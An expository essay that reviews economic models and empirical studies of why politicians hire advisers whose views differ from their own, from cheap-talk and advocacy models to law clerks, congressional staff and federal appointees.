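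In this model, an adviser's loyalty matters only because it keeps him honest. If he is honest, the minister makes the decision she wants with the information he has, so a smaller bias would not improve his advice. She should therefore choose the best-informed adviser among those who will tell her the truth. In Crawford and Sobel's model, any increase in bias makes the advice coarser. The result differs here because the adviser can only report yes or no, so he cannot shade his answer slightly.

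### How much weight the reversal can bear

Migrow and colleagues also work out a case in which advisers have estimates on a continuous scale and the leader has no information of her own. In terms of the tunnel, the ally's estimate can be wrong by up to 2.5 billion and the expert's by up to 50 million, and the ally's bias is again 0.5 billion. The leader does best with both advisers if the expert's bias is below about 1.13 billion, with the expert alone if it is between 1.13 and 1.20 billion, and with the ally alone if it is higher. At 1.20 billion the expert could still tell her something, but so broadly that the ally's poor estimate is more useful.

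The pattern is the same in both cases, but the minister should drop her ally only within a narrow range of expert bias, 150 million euros wide in the first example and 70 million in the second. Few ministers could measure an expert's bias that precisely. If the ally were more accurate, the range would be wider, but the minister would also have less reason to prefer the expert. The range shrinks further if the ally sometimes lies at random, because his word then counts for less and the expert's for more, and both can remain useful for a while. The practical lesson is probably the more general one that an extra adviser can make the others less honest.

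The same logic applies to what the minister finds out for herself. If she had not asked a firm of her own, she could trust the expert up to a bias of 1.67 billion instead of 1.25 billion. An ally whose information repeats hers does less damage, because his report hardly affects her decision and the expert's report still matters almost as much as before.

The expert will be honest only if he also believes that she won't consult the ally. Once he has reported, she would like to hear from the ally too, and might need only a private phone call to do so. A minister with a close circle of friends may find it hard to convince an expert that she will rely on his advice alone. Sending the ally to another department would be more convincing than promising not to ask him.

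The order of hiring changes if the minister is unsure how biased the expert is. Suppose his views may be as close to hers as the ally's are, or much further away. If she consults both, the expert tells the truth only if his views are close to hers. Migrow and colleagues find that, for some biases, she should start with the expert alone and add the ally once she is confident enough that the expert's views are close to hers. A new minister would then rely on experienced officials at first and bring in her own people later, instead of arriving with a team of loyalists.

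The paper's main example of getting this wrong is Boris Johnson, who made Dominic Cummings his most senior adviser in 2019. Cummings shared Johnson's commitment to Brexit, and according to the paper his presence discouraged others from giving honest advice. But the incident it describes, Cummings's dismissal of an adviser to the Chancellor, suggests that people kept quiet because they feared for their jobs. In the model, other advisers lie because the ally's advice makes their own count for less.

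### Why a more able adviser may tell her less

Ability can be a problem even if the minister has only one adviser. Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024), in *Competence and Advice*, study an adviser who has hard information and dislikes change. They have in mind career officials, who serve one minister after another and must carry out each one's decisions.

Suppose the minister plans to spend 5 billion. The right amount differs from the plan by an unknown sum that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 billion. The official would rather keep the plan whatever the facts are. He can hide a study, but showing it to her brings him a reward, such as a promotion or more influence. Suppose this reward is just enough to make up for a change of 0.5 billion. He then shows her the study only if she would respond by changing the plan by less than that. Because he hides evidence for more spending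 as readily as evidence for less, she can't tell from his silence whether to spend more or less, and she keeps the plan.

How much the politician changes the plan depends on how much she trusts the study. Suppose the study shows that the plan is 0.8 billion too small. If the official is very competent, she would add 0.72 billion, so he hides the study. If he is not very competent, she would add only 0.1 billion, so he lets her see it. The more competent official therefore discloses less often, and he hides the studies that would have helped her most.

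The table compares three officials. The first column gives the share of the minister's uncertainty (variance) that each official's evidence would remove if she always saw it. Without advice, her expected squared error is 1, and her gain is the amount by which advice reduces it.

| Official's ability | How often he shows his evidence | Her gain if he may hide it | Her gain if he must show it | Her gain if he must show it but need not look for it |
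|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 83% | 0.053 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.041 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.032 | 0.90 | 0 |

If officials can hide evidence, the weakest of the three is the most useful, and for this reward he is also about the best she could choose at any level of ability. Making officials disclose everything works well if they already have the evidence. But if they can decide whether to investigate, the two able officials stop investigating, because the changes their evidence would bring about matter more to them than the reward. Denisenko and colleagues conclude that leaders should be more cautious about requiring disclosure when the agency is highly competent.

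A study of waste in the US Department of Defense inspired the part about investigating. The department's administrators commissioned it with full access to the data, then restricted who could see it after it found far larger savings than anyone had expected. A weaker study might have found less or been easier to dismiss, and the administrators would have had less reason to keep it from the people who set their budget.

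The argument holds only if the official wants less than half of the change that the minister would make, and if the reward is neither zero nor too large. If he wanted more than half, he would prefer her change to none and would disclose everything, so she should hire the ablest official available. She should also hire the ablest if the reward is large, which in the example means enough to make up for a change of about 1.4 billion. With no reward, the official never discloses anything, so his ability makes no difference.

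Denisenko and colleagues note that the result reverses if the mismatch is of a different kind, where the adviser always wants to spend a fixed amount more than the leader. He then hides findings close to the existing plan and shows her those far from it, and the more able he is, the more often he discloses what he finds. A minister should therefore worry about ability in a conformist who would defend the existing plan against any evidence, but not in an enthusiast who wants every tunnel to be somewhat larger.

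The reward in the model is also the same for every disclosure, however important. A minister who gave more credit for findings that changed her mind would weaken the link between ability and silence. She may find this hard, since it means promoting people who show that her plans were wrong.

### Two advocates or one impartial adviser

A politician could also hire two advisers who each argue for one side, instead of looking for one who will tell her everything. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes the classic case for this, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends its model.

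Suppose the minister plans a medium-sized tunnel. There may be a good reason to enlarge it, such as a new port nearby, and there may be a good reason to shrink it, such as a competing road. Each reason exists half the time, independently of the other. If a reason exists, a search for it finds hard evidence 80 per cent of the time, so a search succeeds 40 per cent of the time overall. Each search takes effort worth 10,000 euros. The minister changes the plan accordingly if she sees evidence for only one side, and leaves it alone if she sees evidence for both or neither.

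The politician wants both searches done, but she cannot write a contract about effort or the quality of evidence, because no court could check whether she had kept to it. She can only tie pay to the decision. An impartial adviser who does no work leaves the plan unchanged, so she has to offer him a bonus for any change.

If the adviser does one search, the plan changes 40 per cent of the time. If he commissions both at once, it changes when exactly one of them succeeds, which happens 48 per cent of the time. The second search often cancels out the first, so it raises his chance of a bonus by only 8 percentage points. The bonus has to be 125,000 euros for the second search to be worth 10,000 euros to him. The minister then pays him 60,000 euros on average for work that is worth 20,000.

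With two advocates, she pays one only if she enlarges the tunnel and the other only if she shrinks it. Each wins if he finds evidence and his opponent doesn't, which happens 24 per cent of the time. A bonus of about 41,700 euros is enough to make him search. On average she pays each of them 10,000 euros, just enough to compensate him for his effort, so the two searches together cost her a third of what the impartial adviser would.

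The difference grows as searches become more successful. If each succeeded half the time, an impartial adviser who did both searches would change the plan no more often than one who did a single search, so no bonus could persuade him to do the second. An adviser who could do the searches one after the other would also stop as soon as he found something, because a second discovery could only lose him the bonus.

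Politicians seldom pay officials for each decision, but career incentives can have a similar effect. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that officials' performance is hard to measure, so governments give them weak financial incentives. Officials work instead for promotion and reputation, often by pursuing one clear mission. A transport official earns a reputation by getting lines built, and a finance official by preventing waste. Tirole uses this to explain why governments have ministries that argue with each other, instead of asking every official to pursue the public interest as a whole.

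Advocates who already believe in their side may need less pay. According to *Partisan Advocates*, partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents, especially if each argues for one side. The minister doesn't want either advocate's view to prevail in general. Unlike in the earlier cases, ideological mismatch helps her here because each advocate has a reason to look for evidence that the other would rather she didn't see.

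### What happens when evidence arrives at different times

Whether advocates are cheap to hire depends on timing. Beniers and colleagues let each advocate search in two rounds and learn after the first what the other has found. If the advocate for a smaller tunnel finds evidence in the first round, the other can at best restore the original plan, so he gives up unless the minister also pays him when that plan is kept. But then he may be paid without working, since the original plan is often kept anyway.

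His chance of success also falls, from 40 per cent in the first search to 13 per cent in the second, because if the first search fails there is probably nothing to find. To keep him searching, the minister has to offer 75,000 euros if the plan stays the same and 150,000 if she enlarges the tunnel. Each advocate then earns 59,000 euros more than his effort is worth. The total for both is 118,000 euros, far more than the 40,000 she saved by using advocates when there was only one round.

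She can avoid this by hearing one advocate first and then setting the terms for the second. If the first finds evidence, she pays the second for restoring the plan, and if he doesn't, she pays the second for changing it. When each has only one round, neither earns more than his effort is worth. Many European governments draw up their budgets in a similar order, with spending ministries making their case before the finance ministry looks for cuts. The drawback is that she either waits longer or gets less thorough research.

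### A rival source can put off the best adviser

Both advocates also have to want the job. Dur and Swank find that a paid consultant can deter advisers close to the politician. Their earlier example can illustrate this. In it, the minister expects the tunnel to be worth 0.1 billion and her ideal adviser expects 0.05 billion.

If the politician would otherwise get no advice, this adviser improves the result by 39 million euros, judged by his own standards and after allowing for his effort. If she would otherwise hire a consultant, he improves it by only 1.4 million, because the consultant would make nearly the same recommendations. The smaller figure counts the consultant's fee as a loss to the adviser, since Dur and Swank assume he cares about public money. If taking the post means giving up other work worth 3 million, he accepts only if no consultant is available.

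Among advisers more sceptical than the minister, the one closest to her views who would still accept the post expects the tunnel to be worth about 25 million. An opponent who expects it to lose 100 million is much keener, because he thinks taking the post would improve the result by 21 million. The minister would even prefer him to the consultant, since her expected payoff, after allowing for his other work, would be 151 million with him and 118 million with the consultant. A second political adviser could have the same effect as the consultant. If people expect somebody sensible to advise the minister anyway, those who broadly agree with that person have little reason to apply.

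### When an opposed pair beats one moderate adviser

If advisers already know the facts and can only say yes or no, two advisers are no better than the better one alone. For example, the minister who values the tunnel at 0.4 + *m* billion wants it when *m* is above −0.4. An enthusiast says yes when *m* is above −0.6, and a sceptic says yes when it is above −0.2. If they agree, she does what she would have done with either one alone. If they disagree, she learns nothing else that could help her choose between them, so she always sides with the same one. She therefore expects 0.48 billion whether she hires either adviser or both. A single adviser with a threshold of −0.3 would give her 0.4875 billion.

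A second adviser is more useful if he has separate information, but it does not help if he leans the opposite way from the first. In the model by Migrow and colleagues, an adviser's honesty depends on the size of his bias, not its direction. An expert who wants a larger tunnel becomes equally unreliable whether the second adviser wants a larger or a smaller one. Migrow and colleagues mention two possible exceptions. The first is Battaglini's result that a leader can learn everything from biased experts if they know all the facts and the decision has several dimensions. The second is their own suspicion that advisers who care about their reputations would be more honest if the leader could check one report against another.

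Opposition is much more useful when the information is hard. In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser who expects more traffic than the minister does hides findings that are mildly disappointing to him, and one who expects less traffic hides findings that are mildly encouraging. If they disagree with her equally in opposite directions, they never hide the same finding, so at least one of them reports any finding that both make. Beniers and colleagues cite an older result by Milgrom and Roberts that opposed parties are especially helpful to a decision maker who does not suspect that silence hides something. A minister who knows what to infer from silence needs the second adviser less.

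Whether she needs one adviser or two also depends on what she already intends to do. If she can only build or not build and already intends to build, evidence in favour won't change her decision, so one opponent who can prove his case may be enough. She needs the enthusiast only if the opponent finds something, and she can ask him for a rebuttal then. Two advocates are more useful when the plan could reasonably move in either direction, and when the reasons for each require separate research.

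Advocates look better when compared with an impartial adviser than they would when compared with the best single adviser. The impartial adviser neglects the second search because he is paid for changing the plan, whether or not the change is right. An adviser who cares about the result and has found a reason to enlarge the tunnel still wants to know about the competing road, because it might show that enlarging the tunnel would be a mistake. If he is a little less committed than the minister, as in the models of effort, he may do both searches without a bonus. Advocates are therefore most useful when officials mainly want credit for getting their way, or when the minister cannot tell who really cares about the result.

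Even then, the two sides need to be similarly able. Suppose in the example that the minister sees evidence for enlarging the tunnel and none for shrinking it. If both advocates find 80 per cent of the evidence there is to find, the chance that she is missing a good reason to shrink it is 17 per cent. If the critic finds only 20 per cent, the chance rises to 44 per cent. A minister with a strong transport department and a weak finance department would gain more from better critics than from another adviser with moderate views on transport.

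## Advisers chosen for legitimacy, blame or commitment

A minister may want an adviser who doesn't share her views even if she expects his research to be no better than a like-minded adviser's. If parliament has to approve a tunnel she wants to build, it may trust his word more than hers. She may also want someone to blame if the tunnel fails, or someone to make a decision that she doesn't trust herself to make.

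### Convincing parliament

Letterie and Swank add a vote to their game, in which the adviser knows *m* and says yes or no. The project goes ahead only if the minister proposes it and parliament approves. The median member, whose views lie in the middle, decides the vote. He values the tunnel at *v* + *m*, where *v* is negative, so he would reject it without advice. He hears the adviser's recommendation and knows which way the adviser leans.

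An adviser with leaning *a* says yes when *m* is above −*a*. After a yes, *m* averages (1 − *a*)/2, so the median member approves only if

*v* + (1 − *a*)/2 ≥ 0.

A doubtful adviser's yes is persuasive because he would have said no to a mediocre tunnel. The minister values the tunnel at 0.4 + *m* billion euros, and after a yes from her like-minded adviser, *m* averages 0.3. That is enough to satisfy a median member whose *v* is −0.3 or higher. In that case the minister hires the like-minded adviser, as she would if she only wanted to learn about the tunnel.

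If *v* is −0.4, parliament rejects everything that the like-minded adviser recommends, so she needs an adviser with a leaning of 0.2 or less. An adviser at 0.2 stops some tunnels that she would have liked, but her expected payoff is still 0.48 billion, compared with 0.49 billion if she had a like-minded adviser and did not need parliament's approval. If *v* is −0.8, she needs an outright opponent with a leaning of −0.6. He recommends building only a fifth of the time, and her expected payoff is 0.24 billion.

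Ministers seldom know exactly how hostile parliament is. In the table, *v* may lie anywhere from −0.8 to −0.2.

| Adviser | Leaning | How often he says yes | Chance that parliament then agrees | Minister's expected payoff | Her payoff if she could decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 0.4 | 70% | 17% | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Neutral | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Best for persuasion | −0.34 | 33% | 79% | 0.28 | 0.40 |
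| As doubtful as the median member is on average | −0.5 | 25% | 92% | 0.26 | 0.40 |

If she could decide alone, the last two advisers would add nothing to the 0.40 billion she would expect without advice, but they are the most useful of the four when she needs votes. The best adviser is still a little keener on the tunnel than the average median member, because she also loses some tunnels whenever she picks an adviser closer to parliament's view.

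Letterie and Swank point out that the median member has a reason to exaggerate his opposition. If his *v* is −0.4 and the minister knows it, she picks an adviser whose yes barely satisfies him, and he gains nothing on average. If he convinces her that it is −0.6, she picks an adviser with a leaning of −0.2, and he gains 0.08 billion. But he has no reason to keep her uncertain about *v*. If it could lie anywhere from −0.9 to −0.1, her best adviser would have a leaning of −0.29, slightly closer to her own.

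The sceptic's endorsement persuades only if parliament knows his leaning and doesn't suspect that the minister bought his support. The minister also benefits if he gives only a yes or a no. If he could prove *m* to a median member whose *v* is −0.4, parliament would approve only tunnels with *m* above 0.4, and the minister would expect 0.33 billion instead of 0.48. A bare yes also gets weaker projects approved, so a minister looking for legitimacy may prefer a respected adviser's endorsement to a detailed report.

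An adviser can also vouch for a leader by staying in his job. *Foreign Policy Appointments* (Malis 2024) models voters who cannot tell whether their leader is a moderate, who responds to the facts, or an extremist, who always wants to fight or always wants to back down. Her defence minister advises her in private and may then resign in protest. Resigning means giving up future influence, and he has more of it to lose under a leader who listens, so voters take a resignation as a sign that she doesn't listen. Voters are reassured if an independent minister stays, but not if a loyalist does, because he would have stayed anyway.

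Malis compares two American defence secretaries. William Perry considered resigning over the rapid expansion of NATO but stayed, because Bill Clinton had let him make his case. James Mattis resigned after failing to talk Donald Trump out of withdrawing troops from Syria.

### Somebody to blame

Fishman and Klunover (2023), in *Don't blame me*, find that under majority voting a politician cannot improve her chances of re-election by choosing a loyal expert and trying to blame him. In their model, she chooses between an independent expert, whose advice the voters see, and a loyal expert, whose advice she can conceal and whom she can blame if the policy fails. Some voters favour a particular policy from the start and others do not. The politician knows which expert is more competent. The voters do not, but they judge the chosen expert's competence from her choice and the policy's outcome.

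A simpler example shows how hiring a loyal expert can count against a minister. Suppose half of all ministers want the best advice and half want cover, and the loyal expert is abler than the independent one a quarter of the time. Ministers who want the best advice hire the loyal expert only when he is abler, while those who want cover always hire him. Out of 200 ministers, 125 then hire him, and 100 of these want cover. When voters see a minister hire him, the chance that she wanted the best advice falls from 50 to 20 per cent, before anything has gone wrong. If the abler expert fails 20 per cent of the time and the less able one 40 per cent, a failure lowers that chance further, to 12.5 per cent. She can say that the expert was incompetent, but she picked him. A minister who cared only about re-election would therefore have a reason to hire the independent expert, even if she wanted cover.

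Governments may still try to shift blame. *Bespoke scapegoats* (Koppl, Pronin and colleagues, 2023) compares six countries to explain why so many governments set up new scientific bodies to deal with Covid-19 when they already had public health agencies. It concludes that such bodies serve to excuse unpopular policies and to take the blame if things go wrong. A government can choose the members, set the agenda and dissolve the body if it becomes awkward. Sweden, the exception among the six, left most of the work to its existing Public Health Agency.

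On this account, the government picks experts who agree with it and with one another, because a unanimous panel is easier to blame and less likely to object. But the experts left out of a narrow panel may attack it in public. A government that wants legitimacy, by contrast, has a reason to hire doubters. Koppl and colleagues recommend that legislatures vet panel members to ensure a broader range of views.

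The six cases suggest this motive but don't establish it, and Koppl and colleagues call their study exploratory. A government might also convene a new panel simply because the disease is new. Poland doesn't fit the theory well, because by April 2020 it had imposed a lockdown almost as strict as Italy's through its established institutions. Its prime minister created a Medical Council only that November, and 13 of the 17 members resigned in protest in January 2022, so even advisers a government appoints for its own purposes may publicly oppose it.

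These findings are compatible with Fishman and Klunover's result, because governments may try to shift blame and fail, or real voters may reason less carefully than those in the model. Koppl and colleagues also cite survey evidence that people trusted the handling of the pandemic more when experts were involved. A panel could therefore help a government by reassuring people, even if nobody blamed the panel for a failure.

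### Giving the decision to somebody stricter

The best-known argument for appointing someone with different preferences comes from monetary policy. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) argues that a society can benefit from appointing a central banker who puts more weight on stable inflation, relative to employment, than the society does.

People sign wage contracts based on the inflation they expect. After that, a little surprise inflation raises output and employment, so even a well-meaning government is tempted to create some. People know this and expect the inflation, so the country gets higher prices without the extra jobs.

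MIT OpenCourseWare's *Time Inconsistency and the Inflation Bias* (2014) sets out a simple version. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by one point. Society would like no inflation and output 2 points above its normal level. Its loss is *w* times the square of inflation plus the square of the shortfall in output, where *w* is the weight on inflation. If people expect inflation of *e*, whoever is in charge does best to choose

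(2 + *e*)/(1 + *w*).

People's expectations are correct only when inflation is 2/*w* per cent, where *w* is the weight the policymaker puts on keeping inflation low. If society's weight is 0.5, a government that shares it produces inflation of 4 per cent, while a central banker with a weight of 2 produces 1 per cent. Output is the same in both cases.

Now suppose the banker only advises. If people expected 1 per cent inflation, the government would want 2 per cent. The banker would recommend 1 per cent, but he has no information that the government lacks, so it would have no reason to listen. People would foresee this, and inflation would be 4 per cent again. His dislike of inflation helps only if he controls the money supply and everybody knows it, so Rogoff's argument is a reason to hand over a decision rather than to seek advice.

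Rogoff explains in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* that Congress may complain that the central banker keeps interest rates too high. The complaint may be sincere, because at that moment Congress would prefer more inflation. It reappoints him anyway because people expect less inflation when they know he will be in charge.

A banker can also be too strict. Suppose that an oil shock or a similar shock hits the economy after people have signed their contracts, and that such shocks have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points of output. The table shows the results under three decision makers.

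| Who decides | Weight on inflation | Average inflation | Output lost after a shock of 3 points | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 0.5 | 4% | 1 point | 13.5 |
| Conservative banker | 2 | 1% | 2 points | 6.75 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation | no limit | 0% | 3 points | 8.5 |

In this example, the best weight is exactly 2. Rogoff proves that, in general, the ideal banker's weight on inflation is large but finite.

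The government may not need a banker with different preferences if it can give him a suitable inflation target. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that a low enough target works better than a strict banker if changes in unemployment do not persist. In the example, a like-minded banker with a target of −4 per cent would produce zero inflation on average and respond to shocks as society wants. The loss would be 5.5. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, find that a strict banker can still be worth appointing if wage setters learn something about the shock before signing contracts and if the government cannot adjust its instructions to every circumstance.

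A more basic objection is that a government can take the power back whenever it likes. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) recalls that referees of his 1985 paper called an independent bank a superficial veil for this reason. He answers that changing the law takes time, and that even a short delay may remove the temptation if the effects of surprise inflation are short-lived. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, mention Lohmann's version, in which the government can overrule the banker but suffers a loss if it does.

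A president can dismiss or ignore her defence minister at any time, so appointing him commits her much less. Malis shows that she can still deter a foreign enemy by appointing a hawk, as long as she would want to follow his advice in a crisis. Suppose fighting back is right in half of all crises, the adviser knows when, and the president's own judgement is right 80 per cent of the time. The adviser may be a hawk who recommends fighting whatever the facts are. If the chance of this is above 25 per cent, she stops following him when her own judgement is against fighting. Appointing him can therefore raise the chance that she fights back from 50 to 62.5 per cent at most. If her own judgement were right 95 per cent of the time, he could raise it only to about 53 per cent. A hawk is less useful to an experienced leader, because her enemies know that she would often overrule him.

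### Information or cover?

Politicians rarely admit that they hired an adviser for cover, so an observer has to judge by what they do. A minister is probably using an adviser for cover if she releases only the reports that support her, or first mentions him when the project fails. Whether she promised, before seeing the advice, to publish it is also revealing. Secrecy alone shows little, because a minister who wants to learn may keep advice private so that her officials can be frank, while one who wants to persuade parliament has to publish it.

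The date of the appointment is also a clue, because an expert whom the minister hires after committing herself can only defend her decision or take the blame. In data from 58 countries between 1963 and 2021, Malis finds that leaders were more likely to have a defence minister from their own party when an election was near, although one might expect them to want an independent minister's protection most at that time. Leaders from dovish parties had a defence minister from their own party in 46 per cent of the years when they faced re-election within two years, and in 37 per cent of other years. For leaders from hawkish parties, the figures were 67 and 61 per cent. Malis's explanation is that voters give a leader less credit for a moderate policy if an independent minister may have forced it on her. The differences are modest, though, and in many of these countries parties bargain over the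 posts.

The most direct test is whether the adviser ever changes the decision. Malis defines an adviser's influence as the chance that the leader acts differently than she would have without him. In the crisis example, an adviser who is certainly unbiased changes her decision 20 per cent of the time. There is still a 33 per cent chance that he changes none of her decisions in five crises, and an 11 per cent chance that he changes none in ten. One therefore cannot tell from a few decisions that a leader ignores her adviser. More influence also does not mean better advice. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the adviser is a hawk who always recommends fighting, he changes 23 per cent of her decisions, but she is right only 95 per cent of the time instead of always.

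Parliament can also make an adviser look more influential than he is. If the minister drops a tunnel after a sceptic advises against it, she may still want it but know that parliament will not approve it. Her reaction to unwelcome advice therefore reveals more about her motives when nobody else could stop her. If she hired the adviser to bind herself to his decisions, she complains about them but lets them stand and appoints him again.

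## What the evidence shows about whom leaders hire and how well mismatch works

Most of the models assume that a politician knows how far each candidate's views are from hers and picks the distance that suits her. To compare this with real appointments, researchers have to measure the distance, but most advisers never publish their views. Researchers therefore use records made for other purposes, such as political donations, voter registration and bills. In the United States, they have used all three to compare judges, members of Congress and presidents with the people who work for them.

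### Judges and their law clerks

American federal judges hire recent law graduates as clerks, usually for a year. A clerk may research the law, write memos on upcoming cases and draft opinions, but the judge decides. This resembles the relationship between adviser and politician in the models. Much of what a clerk finds is hard information, because the judge can look up the cases the clerk cites.

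In *The Political Ideology of Law Clerks* (2016), Bonica, Chilton and colleagues scored clerks by their political donations, assuming that people give to candidates they agree with. The average American donor scores 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Barack Obama scores −1.65 and the Republican Mitt Romney scores 0.88. They were able to score 8,331 clerks, 43 per cent of those on their lists. Three quarters of those scored were to the left of 0, and the average was −0.61.

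To test whether ideology affected who worked for whom, Bonica and colleagues randomly reassigned clerks a thousand times among judges at the same level who were hiring in the same year and part of the country. In every shuffle, clerks assigned to the same judge differed more in ideology, on average, than clerks who actually shared a judge. A judge who was one standard deviation more conservative than another had clerks who were about 0.3 standard deviations more conservative.

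Judges and their clerks match only loosely in their politics. A very conservative judge may be much more conservative than her clerks, and even judges appointed by Republican presidents hired more liberals than conservatives.

The supply of candidates is a simpler explanation for this than Dur and Swank's claim that the best adviser is less committed than the person he advises. Their adviser is still on that person's side, and many of these clerks were not on their judge's side. Bonica and colleagues suggest the supply explanation. Graduates of the top law schools lean heavily to the left, so a conservative judge who wants both excellent grades and conservative views has few people to choose from. Republican appointees hired liberals less often on the appeal courts, which attract more applicants than the district courts, and slightly less often still on the Supreme Court, which can hire almost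 anyone. Judges with more choice seem to hire clerks whose views are closer to their own, as the ally principle predicts, although judges on higher courts may also care more about ideology.

The donation records can't show who did the choosing. Clerks may apply to judges they agree with, and judges who don't care about politics may rely on professors who do. Most of the donations also came years after the clerkship, by which time some clerks may have changed their political views.

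Justice Antonin Scalia was rumoured to hire one liberal clerk a year to work alongside three conservatives. Bonica and colleagues often found exactly one liberal among his clerks in the years after 1988, but almost none after 2005. They could not confirm the rumour, because some of his clerks had never made a donation from which to infer their politics. If the rumour is true, Scalia kept one opponent among several allies, so models with more than one adviser fit his case better than models in which a leader chooses between an ally and an opponent.

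Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *Legal Rasputins?*, then asked whether clerks affect how Supreme Court justices vote. They used the timing of clerk hiring to link changes in clerks' ideology to changes in the justices' votes. Clerks had modest influence overall but substantial influence in cases that were high-profile, legally significant or close. The researchers infer that clerks persuade justices and do not simply decide for them, which makes sense because a busy justice would presumably delegate the minor cases and keep the important ones.

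This result supports one assumption in Che and Kartik's model, that an adviser who does not have the final say can still change a decision by argument. It does not show that clerks who disagree with their justice work harder, or that justices with such clerks decide better.

### Members of Congress and their staff

Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, studied the people who draft bills for members of the US House of Representatives. Their payroll data cover about 15,000 staffers from 2016 to 2022, of whom about 2,800 moved between offices. These moves make it possible to estimate a staffer's leaning without asking him. If an office's bills become more conservative when he arrives, and his old office's bills become less conservative, he probably pulls bills to the right.

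The researchers placed each bill on a left–right scale based on which members voted for and against it. They modelled an office's bills as an average of the views of everyone in the office, giving more weight to people who produce more bills. Representatives accounted for about 70 per cent of the left–right differences between offices. Within each party, staff appeared to offset their employer's views, and without them the bills would have been 22 per cent more extreme. For example, Yvette Clarke's estimated position was more liberal than 98 per cent of the comparison group, while her staff were near the middle of Democratic staff, at the 58th percentile. Ralph Norman, one of the most conservative Republicans, also had staff near the middle of his party.

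Extreme members could end up with more moderate staff without preferring moderate advisers. Kao and Ji found no clear correlation within a party between members' views and those of their staff. If members hired from their own party without regard to ideology, an extreme member would usually have staff more moderate than she is, just as a very tall person usually has shorter colleagues. A moderate member would be just as likely to have staff more extreme than she is.

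The moderating effect also depends on how one estimates the bills' positions. When Kao and Ji used another method, which estimates what a bill proposes instead of where the vote on it split, the effect fell from 22 per cent to about 4, and the margin of error included zero. Both methods infer a staffer's views from the bills his offices produced, so neither can separate what he believes from what he is willing to write for his employer.

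Offices seem to choose staff carefully in other respects. Kao and Ji examined roughly 10 million possible swaps of legislative staff between offices and found only 897 that could have benefited both offices, given each staffer's productivity and pay. Former staffers also told them that people change offices mainly to get promoted. A member of Congress may therefore use party membership as a rough test of loyalty and then hire for ability. Migrow and colleagues draw similar advice from their model, in which the leader picks the best-informed adviser among those who will be honest with her.

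### Presidential appointees

The largest study of this kind covers almost the whole US federal government. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) linked the personnel records of 2.9 million federal employees from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration lists, and matched about two thirds of the employees. The lists show which party most of them registered with, but in fifteen states a data company estimates their party affiliation.

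About one post in 400 is a political appointment. Democrats held about 80 per cent of these posts under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama and about 30 per cent under George W. Bush and Donald Trump. The table shows how much more likely an employee was to belong to a party when that party held the presidency.

| Kind of post | Democrats, under a Democratic president | Republicans, under a Republican president |
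|---|---|---|
| Top presidential appointments, many of which need Senate approval | +25 points | +24 points |
| Politically appointed senior executives | +59 points | +55 points |
| Confidential and policy posts (known as Schedule C) | +55 points | +51 points |
| Career civil servants | −0.2 points | no change |

The swing is smallest among the top appointments, perhaps because presidents need people the Senate will accept. In *Senate Gate-Keeping, Presidential Staffing of "Inferior Offices," and the Ideological Composition*, Bonica, Chen and Johnson (2015) found that nominees were less likely to be approved the further they were ideologically from the chair of the relevant Senate committee. They also found more extreme people in Schedule C posts, which don't need the Senate's approval, than in posts that do.

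When presidents can choose freely, they mostly choose from their own side. This fits the ally principle, but party registration is too coarse to distinguish that principle from its closest rival, Ilinov and colleagues' model. In that model, a politician who is 80 per cent sure of a project should hire somebody who is 67 per cent sure. Both people might well belong to the same party, so voter lists would show them as a match. Donations give a finer measure, and the extreme Schedule C appointees don't look much like advisers with doubts. But many of them may have jobs that require loyalty more than research.

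### When an adviser comes from the other party

Obama's well-known appointment of a Republican, Ray LaHood, as Transportation Secretary shows how little one can learn from a single case. *Obama steps across party lines to fill Transportation post* (Los Angeles Times, 2008) reported that the choice would fulfil a pledge to put a Republican in the cabinet. According to The Washington Times (2009), Obama called LaHood "the best person for the job regardless of party" and spoke of reviving a bipartisan spirit.

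Time, in *Ray LaHood*, described Obama's choice of LaHood as part of a tradition, because Bush had given the same post to a Democrat, Norman Mineta. It also mentioned that LaHood was a close friend of Obama's chief of staff and would oversee a huge programme of public works. Obama may therefore have wanted LaHood for his ability, his contacts in Congress or his party label, and could have had any of these reasons even if the two men agreed about transport.

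Party labels are a poor guide to how closely an appointee's views match the leader's. American law requires dozens of federal agencies to balance the parties among their leading members. *Partisan Balance With Bite* points out that a president can satisfy such a rule by appointing members of the other party who sympathise with her. To see whether presidents do this, Feinstein and Hemel (2018) used donations to estimate the views of 578 appointees to 23 agencies over 36 years. They found that the rules had at most a modest effect on the agencies' ideological make-up until the early 1990s, and a stronger one from the mid-1990s onwards. A likely reason is that liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats had become harder to find. A president who appoints someone from the other party today therefore probably gets more disagreement than one who did so in 1980.

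### The same officials under friendly and opposed presidents

These studies measure distance, but not whether it helps or harms the work. Spenkuch and colleagues tested this for procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government. They are career civil servants, so they keep their jobs when a new president takes over. A Democratic officer works under a Democratic president in some years and a Republican in others, and neither president chose her.

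To see how the comparison works, suppose a Democratic officer's contracts overran their planned cost by 20 per cent under Bush and 18 per cent under Obama, while a Republican officer's overran by 17 and then 17.2 per cent. The Democrat's overruns fell by 2 points, but part of this may come from something that affected everybody, such as cheaper materials. The Republican went through the same changes, and her overruns rose by 0.2 points. The difference between the two trends, 2.2 points, counts the effect of alignment twice, because one officer gained a president of her own party when the other lost one. The effect is therefore half of this, or 1.1 points. Differences in the officers' abilities don't affect the estimate, because the method compares each officer with herself.

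The actual estimate was also 1.1 points, with an error range of about 0.3 to 1.9. It is based on 1.1 million service and construction contracts from 2004 to 2019 and 15,187 officers, excluding the Department of Defense. The table breaks the estimate down by contract type.

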